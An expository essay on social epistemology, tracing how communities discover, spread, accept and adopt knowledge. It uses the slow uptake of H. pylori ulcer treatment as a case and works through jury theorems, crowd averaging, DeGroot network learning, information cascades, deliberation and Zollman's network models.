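# Social and institutional conditions for good collective reasoning and the adoption of knowledge

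## What it means for a community to reason well and adopt knowledge

Social epistemology is the study of how social relations and institutions help or hinder people in gaining knowledge. Most of what anyone believes comes from other people, so the field covers subjects as different as gossip and particle physics. Much of the research concerns epistemic communities, which are groups that use shared standards to produce and judge knowledge on a subject. These communities differ in how often and how quickly they reach correct conclusions, and in whether anyone acts on their findings.

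### From discovery to use

The treatment of peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut, shows how long a community can take to accept a discovery and put it into practice. For much of the twentieth century doctors blamed ulcers on stress and diet, and later on stomach acid. In 1982 two Australian physicians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, linked ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can clear. Other doctors were slow to accept the link, and an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. In 1995, according to the *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment* by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 5 percent of ulcer patients received antibiotics, while about 75 percent still took mainly acid-suppressing drugs.

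Ignorance of the discovery does not explain those figures. CDC's *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997) cites national surveys from 1994 and 1996 in which about 90 percent of primary-care doctors and stomach specialists named the bacterium as the main cause of ulcers. Yet primary-care doctors reported giving acid-suppressing drugs to about half of their patients with first-time ulcer symptoms without testing for the bacterium. Some of those patients may have had no ulcer, so this number and the 5 percent measure different things, but both suggest that doctors' practice lagged well behind their beliefs.

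There are four steps between an open medical question and a cured patient. The first is discovery, when someone finds the answer and has evidence for it. Diffusion is the spread of the finding through a population over time. Persuasion occurs when people who hear of the finding change what they believe. Adoption occurs when a person or organisation decides to rely on the finding or use the practice.

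Any of the four steps (discovery, spread, persuasion and adoption) can fail while the others succeed. In the case of ulcers, the discovery had not been made before 1982. In the 1980s the finding was in print but doctors were not persuaded, and by the mid-1990s the problem was adoption. As an example of a failure to spread knowledge, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, cites Henry Cavendish, the English natural philosopher who kept important discoveries to himself. The steps can also occur out of order, since a doctor can follow a guideline that she privately doubts.

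Confusing the steps leads to the wrong remedy. When the CDC surveyed 2,512 American adults in 1997, 27 percent agreed that a bacterial infection causes ulcers and about 60 percent agreed that stress does. The agency attributed this to lack of awareness, but the survey measured agreement with each statement, so its results did not distinguish people who had never heard of the bacterium from people who had heard of it and dismissed it. The agency also concluded that doctors needed more education, though nine in ten already knew the cause. Mailed brochures may have helped with details such as which drugs to combine, but they could do little for a doctor who knew all this and prescribed the old drug out of habit.

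Wide adoption does not show that a belief is true either. Doctors used to treat ulcers with bed rest and bland food, and later with antacids and acid blockers, although the ulcers kept coming back. What an outsider can infer from the number of people who hold a belief depends on how they came to hold it. The agreement of a thousand doctors is strong support for a belief if each of them weighed the evidence, but if they all copied the same textbook, it is worth about as much as the textbook alone.

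Several disciplines study these steps, and until recently they had little contact with each other. Philosophers ask when it is reasonable to take someone's word. Sociologists study how scientists work and what makes them agree, and political scientists study how expert advice reaches governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes two traditions that are more mathematical. One, which goes back to the 1960s, models the spread of an idea like the spread of a virus. The other uses game theory to study how rewards and communication affect what scientists find. Astola and Alfano (2024), in the journal *Social Epistemology*, point out that a community's structure matters more as it grows, because members specialise and come to depend on whoever connects them to the rest.

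### Judging practices by truth

In *Social Epistemology*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1999) argues that a social practice is intellectually good if, on average, it increases the true belief of the people who use it. He calls this approach veritistic, meaning truth-centred. Agreement has no value of its own in this approach, so a community gains nothing intellectually by agreeing that the earth is flat, even if the agreement keeps the peace.

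Goldman makes the idea exact with credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If a statement is true and a person's credence in it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, she has gained; if the statement is false, the same rise is a loss. Suppose a doctor has credence 0.4 that a patient's ulcer is bacterial. She orders a test that comes out positive for 80 percent of bacterial ulcers and 20 percent of others. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, gives her new credence after a positive result:

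(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.73

After a negative result, the same rule gives about 0.14. If the ulcer is bacterial, she will see a positive result 80 percent of the time, so her average credence after the test is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.14, or about 0.61, which is nearer the truth than 0.4. If the ulcer is not bacterial, her average credence falls to about 0.26, which is also nearer the truth. Goldman and Moshe Shaked proved that, in general, a person who reasons this way can expect her credence to move nearer the truth, provided she is not already certain, the test discriminates at all, and she has its error rates right.

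The last proviso also applies to evidence from other people. If a colleague's report replaces the test, the same arithmetic holds, but the doctor has to know how often the colleague is wrong. Goldman concedes that this is hard. In some sciences it may be nearly impossible without trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) recounts John Hardwig's 1985 observation that in large physics experiments each specialist must accept results he cannot evaluate, so no participant fully understands the evidence for the joint conclusion.

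### Norms, causes and criticism

More than half a century before Goldman, Merton asked what makes such trust reasonable, and he looked for the answer in four moral rules of scientific life. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, whatever the race, nationality or standing of the person who makes it. "Communism", which Merton put in quotation marks, makes findings common property, so discoverers get recognition but must disclose their findings in full. Disinterestedness means that fellow experts police the work closely enough that honesty is in a scientist's own interest. Merton saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually selfless. Organized skepticism requires scientists to suspend judgment on a belief until it has been scrutinized using evidence and logic.

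Of the four steps, communism helps with spread, and universalism and skepticism help with persuasion. The norms help less with adoption by outsiders, who, as Merton observed, often cannot tell real scientific authority from borrowed authority.

Merton inferred the norms of science from what scientists praise and condemn, and he knew that scientists break them. In 1914 eminent scholars on both sides of the war denounced enemy science. Merton counted even this as support for the norm of universalism, because each side accused the other of nationalist bias. The argument has some force, but it makes the norms hard to refute with evidence of how scientists behave. His remark that fraud is virtually absent from science is harder to defend. The Stanford entry on scientific knowledge lists several later cases of fraud, including Cyril Burt's falsified data on class and intelligence. It also notes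 that scientists repeat only some experiments and take many results on trust, which makes exposure less likely and therefore less of a deterrent.

In the 1970s a group of sociologists in Edinburgh took a different approach, which David Bloor named the Strong Programme. His 1976 book set out its four requirements, which the course notes *SOCI 325* reproduce. A sociology of knowledge should look for the causes of belief. It should be impartial, explaining both true and false beliefs, and symmetrical, using the same types of cause to explain both. It should also apply to itself.

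Critics have taken Bloor's symmetry requirement to mean that evidence does not matter. The Stanford entry on social epistemology, for example, reads it as denying that facts and evidence help to explain what scientists believe. Bloor rejects that reading. In Briatte (2007), *Interview with David Bloor*, he says that symmetry requires equal curiosity about true and false beliefs and does not make them equally valid. His original wording supports him, since the first requirement expressly allows for causes other than social ones. Read this way, symmetry is useful to historians. The fact that the bacterium causes ulcers cannot fully explain why doctors came to believe that it does, because it caused ulcers just as much in 1984, when few of them believed it. A historian also has to find out what changed after that.

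The philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, keeps the sociologists' point that logic and observation do not settle scientific judgment alone, and keeps Goldman's interest in telling good practice from bad. Her argument starts from a gap. Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. A correlation between a hormone and a behaviour, for instance, is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such things and are not mere by-products. Scientists seldom state these assumptions, and social values can ride in on them. The remedy is criticism from people who do not share them, and for criticism to work Longino asks four things of a community:

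- recognised venues where criticism can appear
- uptake, meaning that people respond to criticism and sometimes change their minds
- public standards that say what counts as a relevant objection, and are themselves open to objection
- "tempered equality" of intellectual authority among those who take part

Longino allows that the final list may look different. She also raises a greater difficulty, which is that an assumption shared by every member escapes criticism however good the procedures are, and may even be strengthened by them. If every specialist at a well-run seminar believes that acid causes ulcers, the discussion will improve their work on acid but won't lead them to question whether acid is the cause. Longino proposes bringing in critics from other communities, though she grants that the right critics may be far away or not yet born.

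She also explains why truth cannot be the only goal. There are too many truths for anyone to look for all of them. Which ones a community looks for depends on its questions, and those depend on what people want the answers for. Goldman's measure can rank two ways of answering a question, but it is less useful for judging whether the question was worth asking.

### Experts who advise governments

Political scientists use "epistemic community" in a narrower sense. Peter Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, defines it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes problems in their domain, criteria for judging evidence, and a policy project.

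In Haas's account, expert networks gain influence when governments are uncertain. Governments facing a technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, may not know what their own interests are. They turn to specialists, who explain causes and consequences and in doing so define the options. If the specialists then win posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes part of how those institutions make policy. The studies in the special issue tested this account by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and by comparing countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not. The studies also found limits. John Ikenberry's, on postwar economic planning, suggested that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

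Haas's definition of an epistemic community does not require the experts to be right. They judge validity by criteria internal to the group, so a network can meet the definition and come to dominate a ministry while being wrong about the world. The concept therefore describes one way policymakers can come to adopt ideas, whether or not those ideas are accurate. The evidence for it is also thinner than its fame suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most studies examined a single group of scientists.

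### Four yardsticks

Together, these writers suggest four ways to measure how well a community reasons and adopts knowledge. The first is accuracy, or how close its beliefs are to the truth. The second is speed, or how quickly it reaches accurate beliefs. The third is the range of questions it explores, which matters because a group can be accurate and quick by sticking to what it already knows. The fourth is whether people making decisions, for example in a clinic or a ministry, rely on what the community has found.

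A community cannot always do well on all four at once. Eleven years passed between the first published report on *H. pylori* and the official advice to treat it, in a country where ulcers were the main cause of about 6,500 deaths a year. A rule that doctors should act on promising new papers would have saved much of that time. But doctors following that rule would also have acted on Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which claimed a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and was not debunked for twelve years. The rule improves speed and use but reduces accuracy, and nobody could have known in the first year which of the two papers was right.

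This choice is especially difficult for people who study the risks of advanced AI, because some of the harms they worry about have not happened yet, and if they wait for certainty it may be too late to act. The companies and governments that would have to act on a finding are often not the ones that made it. Some in the field also think its research agendas neglect such questions.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

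Research on these matters is of five main kinds, each with different strengths. A mathematical model shows what follows from its assumptions. It can prove that an effect is possible or that a plausible argument has a hole in it, but not that any real laboratory resembles the model. Experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher decides at random who sees what, but the participants are often strangers working for an hour on a puzzle with a known answer. Field trials also randomise, among working doctors or officials, and so give the best evidence on what changes practice. They seldom show whether the practice was based on a truth. Publication records cover millions of papers and many decades, though a citation is a poor sign of belief and an even poorer one of use. Causes are also hard to isolate in these records because scientists choose their own topics and colleagues. Researchers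 can sometimes get round that with a natural experiment, a real event that affects some people and not others almost at random. Case histories follow a finding through all four steps and recover the reasons people gave at the time, but the cases are not a representative sample. Writers retell the ulcer story because Warren and Marshall turned out to be right, and readers can't learn from it how many other claims were resisted in the same way for good reason.

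## Theory: when voting, averaging and copying lead a group to the truth

The oldest mathematical result about group accuracy is a theorem on juries that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet assumed that voters are competent, meaning that each has the same chance of being right and that this chance is above one half. He also assumed that they are independent, so that knowing whether one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. If both assumptions hold, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

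### Majority votes

Suppose each voter is right 60 percent of the time. The majority is then right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11, and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the right answer. Over many tosses, the share of correct ones settles near 60 percent, and a majority needs only more than half. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

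Voters who cast secret ballots and never meet can still make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent, because they share evidence, concepts and methods (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). In Dietrich and List's (2004) *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence correctly, and the jurors' misreadings are independent. But the evidence itself can mislead, as when the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Adding jurors cancels out the misreadings but can't correct misleading evidence, so as the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

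Suppose the evidence misleads in one case in ten, and each juror reads it correctly 60 percent of the time. The majority's chance of being right is then as follows:

| Voters | Independent errors | Shared evidence, misleading one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 58% |
| 11 | 75% | 70% |
| 101 | 98% | 88% |
| Very many | near 100% | near 90% |

An opinion leader does similar damage. Dietrich and Spiekermann report in *Jury Theorems* that a group whose members sometimes copy a leader becomes almost certain to be right as it grows only if each voter copies with a probability below 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the voter's own accuracy. For voters who are right 60 percent of the time, the limit is one in six. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only by ignoring him and judging correctly herself. At the limit, the chance of this is 5/6 × 0.6, or one half, so adding voters no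 longer makes the majority more likely to be right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence, are almost never true together. Within a single case, once the evidence and everything else the voters share are fixed, their remaining errors may well be independent. But if the evidence in that case is misleading, voters are more often wrong than right, so the competence assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem assumes only that helpful cases are at least as common as equally harmful ones. Larger groups then still do better than small ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. This seems to be the most we should conclude from Condorcet's theorem when the evidence is limited and everyone shares it.

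Whether a larger group does better depends on who joins. If one person is right 80 percent of the time and two newcomers are each right 60 percent of the time, a majority of the three is right only about 74 percent of the time. This group would do best to let the expert decide, but it would need to know who the expert is.

### Averages

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no, and a group can answer them by averaging its members' guesses. Call the true value t, a single guess g and the average guess m. Each person's error has two parts:

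g − t = (g − m) + (m − t)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term disappears because the guesses' distances from their own average add up to zero, which leaves:

mean of (g − t)² = mean of (g − m)² + (m − t)²

The mean of (g − m)² is the variance, the usual measure of how far the guesses spread. Rearranging gives an identity that often goes by the name of the diversity prediction theorem:

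squared error of the average = mean squared individual error − variance of the guesses

Suppose three people guess 80, 100 and 150, and the true value is 100. Their squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, with a mean of about 967. The average guess is 110, and the guesses have a variance of about 867. Subtracting the variance from the mean squared error leaves 100, which is the squared error of the average guess.

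The identity holds for any set of guesses, so the average can never be worse than the typical member by this measure. Spreading the guesses out does not by itself make a group more accurate. If the guesses were 60, 100 and 170, the variance and the mean squared individual error would both rise by 1,200, and the average would still be 110. More disagreement helps only if it does not make the individual guesses less accurate.

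The identity also does not guarantee that a large crowd gets close to the truth, because errors do not cancel if most people lean the same way. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng et al., 2026) separates a crowd's expected squared error into random scatter, which shrinks as independent guessers join, and systematic bias, which may not shrink. Most theoretical work assumes there is no systematic bias, but the empirical studies the paper cites suggest that people's guesses are usually biased. If everyone leans the same way, the least biased estimate comes from giving all the weight to the least biased people. If some lean high and others low, the right weights can make their biases cancel. Both remedies require knowing who leans which way, which is possible for forecasters with a track record but much harder for a new kind of question.

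### Opinions that pass through a network

In most groups people hear one another's opinions before anyone takes an average. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of this, in which everyone repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions of the people she listens to. Suppose Ruth guesses 80, Sam 100 and Tess 150. In each round Ruth averages Sam's and Tess's previous guesses, Sam copies Ruth's, and Tess copies Sam's. After one round Ruth's guess is 125, Sam's is 80 and Tess's is 100. After many rounds all three settle on 102.

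That figure is a weighted average of the original guesses, with weights of two fifths for Ruth, two fifths for Sam and one fifth for Tess. A person's weight, or influence, is the sum of the influence of everyone who listens to her, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives her. Tess gets only half of Ruth's attention, so she has half of Ruth's influence. If Ruth and Tess had swapped guesses at the start, the group would have settled on 116.

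Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when repeatedly averaging neighbours' opinions leads a large society to the truth. Assuming that each person's initial opinion is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero, they proved that the consensus approaches the truth as the population grows if and only if the largest share of influence held by any one person shrinks towards zero. If one person keeps a fifth of the influence however large the population becomes, a fifth of her initial error remains in everyone's final opinion.

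A person can hold lasting influence without attracting much attention. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, each follower listens only to herself and a single leader. If each follower gives the leader 1 percent of her attention, and the leader gives the followers 1 percent of hers in total, the leader has half of all the influence, however many followers she has. The leader's influence depends on the balance between the attention she gets and the attention she gives. Golub and Jackson show that a society will be accurate if no small group gets vastly more attention than it gives, and if small groups also listen widely enough to the rest of the population.

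You can't judge whether a group is right by how quickly it agrees. If everyone listens only to one person, they agree at once and share that person's error. A group whose members each give nearly all the weight to their own opinion and spread the rest evenly across the group takes very long to agree, but ends near the truth.

The theorem assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. In *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), Abhijit Banerjee and three co-authors drop that assumption. The weight of an informed person's signal then depends on how many people it reaches before any other signal does, and on how well connected those people are. Networks that would use all the evidence under DeGroot's rule may use only a fraction of it. This matters for new scientific questions, on which most people have no view until they hear one.

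### Copying choices

In DeGroot's model, people tell one another what they think, but they naively count an opinion again each time it comes back to them through someone else. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people reason perfectly but see only others' actions, not their opinions.

Suppose doctors decide in turn whether to adopt a new drug, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has one piece of private evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time, and can see the earlier doctors' choices but not their evidence. Ann goes first and follows her evidence. Bob can infer Ann's evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin.

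Now suppose that Ann and Bob both adopted the drug, and it is Carol's turn. If the drug is better, the chance of seeing these two choices is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595

because Ann's evidence must be favourable, and Bob's must be favourable too or his coin must land on adoption. If the drug is worse, the chance is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195

Before she looks at her own evidence, Carol's credence that the drug is better is therefore 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.75. Unfavourable evidence of her own would lower it only to about 0.57, so she adopts the drug either way. Dan, who comes next, knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. So is everyone after him. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so no new evidence reaches the group.

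If Ann and Bob choose differently, their evidence cancels out and Carol starts afresh, as Ann did. When the drug is better, each new pair of doctors starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and none with probability 0.21. Eventually some pair starts a cascade, and the chance that it is correct is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 percent.

So a line of a thousand doctors does barely better than Ann, who was right 70 percent of the time by herself. If the first 11 doctors had instead pooled their evidence and followed the majority of it, they would have been right 92 percent of the time. With 101 doctors, they would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand cases. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a real case in which patients turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

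Better information for one person can make the group less accurate. If Ann's evidence were right 71 percent of the time and everyone knew it, Bob and everyone else would always follow her, so the whole line would be right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. Courts have long had a partial remedy, as in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted from most junior to most senior so that the junior ones could not simply defer.

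### What breaks a cascade

Strong private evidence can break a cascade. In the example, a doctor whose own evidence is more than about 75 percent reliable will act on it against the crowd, and later doctors can learn from her choice. If there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, the group eventually settles on the truth. But this may take a very long time, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that such slow learning may look the same as no learning.

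Public evidence can also break a cascade, and it need not be strong. A cascade rests on the choices of the two doctors who started it, however many have joined since. A published finding no more reliable than one doctor's private evidence is therefore enough to make the next doctor consult her own again. This prediction is a reason not to treat every stubborn consensus as a cascade. Habit, for example, explains the slow change in ulcer treatment better than rational copying does, since many doctors already believed the published evidence. But a finding slightly more reliable than private evidence will start a cascade of its own if it comes out before Ann decides.

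The most thorough remedy is for people to pass on their reasons along with their choices. The shared evidence then keeps growing, and the group's accuracy approaches certainty. Even a little stubbornness helps, because it makes choices more informative. If Bob overrated his own evidence and followed it, instead of tossing a coin, whenever it conflicted with Ann's choice, the chance that the line ends up right would rise from 75 to about 81 percent.

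Allowing finer choices than yes or no can have the same effect, though not always. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider people who choose a number between 0 (reject) and 1 (adopt) and whose penalty is the square of their error. If the only options are 0, ½ and 1, the first person chooses ½ as the safe option whatever her evidence, and nobody ever learns anything. With five evenly spaced options, the typical long-run error falls from 0.5 to less than 0.2.

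### Talking before voting

People who discuss a question before they vote may share their reasons selectively. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, prove a jury theorem for this situation. In their model a fixed stock of evidence bears on two options, and the better option is the one with more items in its favour. Each person draws the same number of items at random and votes for the option that more of them support. Anyone who disagrees with the majority then reveals all their evidence for the option they voted for. Everyone takes in the new items and votes again, and this continues until nobody has anything to add.

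Suppose there are 100 items, of which 60 favour the better option and 40 the worse one. In a very large group whose members each find an odd number of items, the first vote is almost certainly right, for Condorcet's reason. But now only the minority speaks, and between them its members hold all 40 items for the worse option. The outcome depends on how much each person knew at the start:

- If each person found 40 items or fewer, nobody has enough favourable evidence to outweigh the 40 items she has just heard. Support for the better option vanishes, and the discussion ends because no one is left to disagree.
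- If each found more than 40 but fewer than 65, most people switch to the worse option, but a few hold out. They are now the minority, so they reveal all 60 items for the better option, and everyone switches back.
- If each found more than about 68, most people know enough to keep their opinion, and the majority stays right.

Discussion in these large groups can therefore only preserve a correct vote or ruin it. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that the range in which discussion does harm is perhaps the more realistic one, since few people study 40 percent of the evidence before forming an opinion. The harm occurs because most members stay silent. If everyone shared all the evidence they had studied, a large enough group would see all 100 items and choose correctly.

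Discussion helps when some members, but not a majority, start out supporting the truth. Bauer and Haret simulated groups whose members knew little and were somewhat more likely to come across evidence for the worse option. Supporters of the better option were often in the minority, so they spoke up, and the group usually ended up right. The number of rounds of discussion also matters. Bauer and Haret prefer academic reviewing, where reviewers can reply as often as they need to, over Google Maps, where a business can answer a customer's review but the customer cannot reply.

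Dietrich and Spiekermann are more hopeful about discussion. They grant that it makes people's votes more alike, but argue that ideally it also gives each voter more evidence, which makes misleading cases rarer. The two accounts are compatible. Discussion raises the highest accuracy a group can reach if it brings out evidence from all sides, but can lower it if only one side has a reason to speak.

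People may also keep quiet because they lose something by sharing. *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (Wang, Civilini and colleagues, 2026) models people who estimate the mix of colours in a box of balls, lose something each time they tell their neighbours what they have drawn, and tend to imitate neighbours who do well. It compares all 21 ways of connecting five people. If everyone shared, linking everyone to everyone gave the best estimates, but people in that network were the least willing to share. The best network overall was a ring, in which each person has two neighbours.

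### Diversity against ability

People can differ in how they look for an answer as well as in what they know. Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a random team from a diverse pool of capable problem solvers does better than a team of the best individual performers. Each solver in their model has a set of search methods and stops when none of them improves the current solution. A teammate with different methods may then be able to improve it, but one with the same methods gets stuck at the same point. In a large pool, the best solvers tend to use similar methods, so a team of them can do little more than one of them alone. Page later used this reasoning in *Making the Difference* to argue that corporate spending on diversity makes good business sense.

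In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson called Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and their paper a misuse of mathematics. The theorem makes strong assumptions, including that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the pool can improve on it. A large enough random team will then almost certainly include someone who can make progress wherever another member gets stuck, while the team of top performers is in effect many copies of a single solver. Thompson also attributed the random team's success to randomness. Defenders of the model reply that a team succeeds because its members use varied methods, whether or not they were chosen at random.

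In Hong and Page's simulation, solutions have random values, so finding a good one gives no clue to where a better one lies, and "ability" on such a problem hardly resembles expertise. On smoother problems, where good solutions lie near other good ones, teams of the best performers do better than diverse teams, although a larger stock of possible methods can give diverse teams the advantage again. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of whether or when it does.

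## Theory: how communication among scientists affects which theory wins

In Condorcet's and DeGroot's models, people receive their evidence once and then combine it. Scientists keep gathering evidence, and what they gather depends on what they already believe, since few people spend years testing a theory they think is wrong. If a community gives up on a good theory, it stops producing the results that could correct the mistake.

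### Testing what you favour

In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of how people learn from their own and each other's results, and Zollman (2007) applied it to scientists in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*. Suppose a group of doctors has two treatments for the same disease. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, say 55 or 45 percent of the time, but nobody knows which. Each doctor starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better. In each round she gives her patients the new treatment if her credence is above one half, and the old one otherwise. She then uses Bayes' rule to update her credence on her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler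 with two slot machines also has to choose between playing the one that seems to pay better and learning more about the other.

Take a doctor whose credence is 0.55. She tries the new treatment on 10 patients, and it works for 4 of them. Each success is 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, times as likely if the new treatment is the better one, and each failure is 9/11 times as likely. The 4 successes cancel 4 of the 6 failures, so only the two surplus failures count. Her odds were 11 to 9, and Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

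11/9 × (9/11)² = 9/11

Odds of 9 to 11 correspond to a credence of 0.45, so she goes back to the old treatment and can no longer learn about the new one from her own results. Even if the new treatment is better, a batch of 10 patients will turn out this badly or worse about 26 percent of the time.

Suppose she is in a group of six doctors who all have a credence of 0.55, and the other five each have 5 successes in 10, which leaves the odds unchanged. If everyone sees every result, all six count the same two surplus failures, their credence falls to 0.45, and they drop the new treatment. Nobody in the model ever tests it again. If the six instead form a ring, in which each doctor hears only from the colleague on either side, the unlucky doctor and her two neighbours give up, while the other three have seen nothing discouraging and keep testing. If a doctor who is still testing then has 6 successes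 in 10, a neighbour who had given up returns to 0.55 and starts testing again.

Zollman simulated rings, wheels (rings with one extra doctor who talks to everybody) and complete networks (where everybody talks to everybody), and then every possible network of six doctors. More links made the doctors agree sooner but less often on the truth. This pattern, which appears in some models, is called the Zollman effect. In a second paper in 2010, Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as sparse links, because doctors with extreme starting beliefs keep testing for longer. Both provide what he called transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for each to be tested properly but not so long that it prevents agreement. Doctors who are both stubborn and poorly connected may learn so slowly that they hardly agree at all.

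Zollman illustrated the effect with stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study by the physician Eddy Palmer suggested that bacteria could not live in the stomach. On the usual account, the study was so influential that researchers stopped looking for them, and if fewer people had read it, someone might have found *H. pylori* sooner. But in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. If they are right, researchers did stop testing the hypothesis too early, but not because a single misleading result reached everybody.

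### How far the effect holds

In Zollman's simulations the better treatment worked 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. This difference is very hard to detect, since even a batch of 1,000 patients on the better treatment will show more failures than successes about 46 percent of the time. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner 2016) reran the simulations with easier problems, at least 10,000 times per setting. With six doctors and 1,000 trials each per round, doctors in the ring were right only about 2 percentage points more often than those in the complete network when the better treatment worked 51 percent of the time. From 53 percent upwards there was no gap, because batches with more failures than successes become rare. They make up about 25 percent of all batches at a success rate of 51 percent, and about 3 percent at 53.

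The benefit of cutting links also depends on the size of the community. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average to agree and the ring 1,977. The gap in accuracy widens when researchers run smaller batches of trials. So cutting links improves accuracy when there are few researchers, little data and almost no difference between the theories. As Rosenstock and her co-authors point out, this is also when researchers most need to see each other's results.

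They never saw the effect reverse in the models closest to Zollman's, but it does reverse in some related ones. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled agents who sometimes try the option they think is worse. When the agents did this often, the complete network did better than the ring, because the community didn't need isolation to keep testing both options. More links also help in models where one member is biased and tries to win over the rest.

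To use such a model for advice, a community would have to know whether it has biased members, how readily people explore, and how much better one theory is than the other, which is what it is trying to find out. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore conclude that a particular community cannot use these models to choose its network. They think only results that hold across many settings and model designs can support advice, and that by this standard reducing communication is bad advice. They recommend gathering more data, or having some people test the option that currently looks worse.

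Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compare five ways to prevent early agreement on a bad theory, including cutting links between scientists, larger communities, stronger initial beliefs and better learning methods. Gains in accuracy often use a lot of resources. *A social defense of strategic epistemic isolation* argues that isolation can help a community when some members choose it and specific conditions hold. But this argument does not answer the objection that a community usually can't check those conditions in advance.

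Temporary isolation is more clearly useful for checking a result. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced images of a black hole, had four teams process the data by different methods without talking to each other before comparing their pictures. This kept one team's mistake from spreading to the others, so their agreement was better evidence. Because all four teams were working on the same question, the benefit came from independent errors, as in Condorcet's theorem, and not from continuing to test an unpopular theory.

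### Variety that lasts long enough

Transient diversity does seem to help across models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reviewed six families of models from philosophy, economics, biology and management research. In one, simulated agents look for the highest point on a landscape with many peaks, and a group that copies its best member too quickly gets stuck on a minor peak. In another, players combine ingredients into potions, and successful potions become ingredients for later ones. Small groups that met only occasionally did better than a single population in which everyone could see everything, because each group brought discoveries that the others could build on. In a model of firms, the company learned more when employees were slow to adopt its official beliefs.

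Smaldino and his co-authors argue that sparse networks, infrequent contact, copying errors, reluctance to change and distrust of outsiders all work in the same way. They either widen the range of solutions that people try or delay agreement until people have tried more of them, and this always takes more time. The main exceptions to this pattern are problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, and groups whose members have conflicting goals.

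The claim is broad, but the models behind it share several assumptions: people can compare any two solutions, agree on which is better, prefer the best one they know of, and share information willingly. In practice, scientists often disagree about whether a result supports a theory at all. In some models that represent theory choice differently, diversity is associated with success only under special conditions. The amount of diversity a group needs also varies with the problem, so nobody can work out from the principle alone how long to keep a disagreement going.

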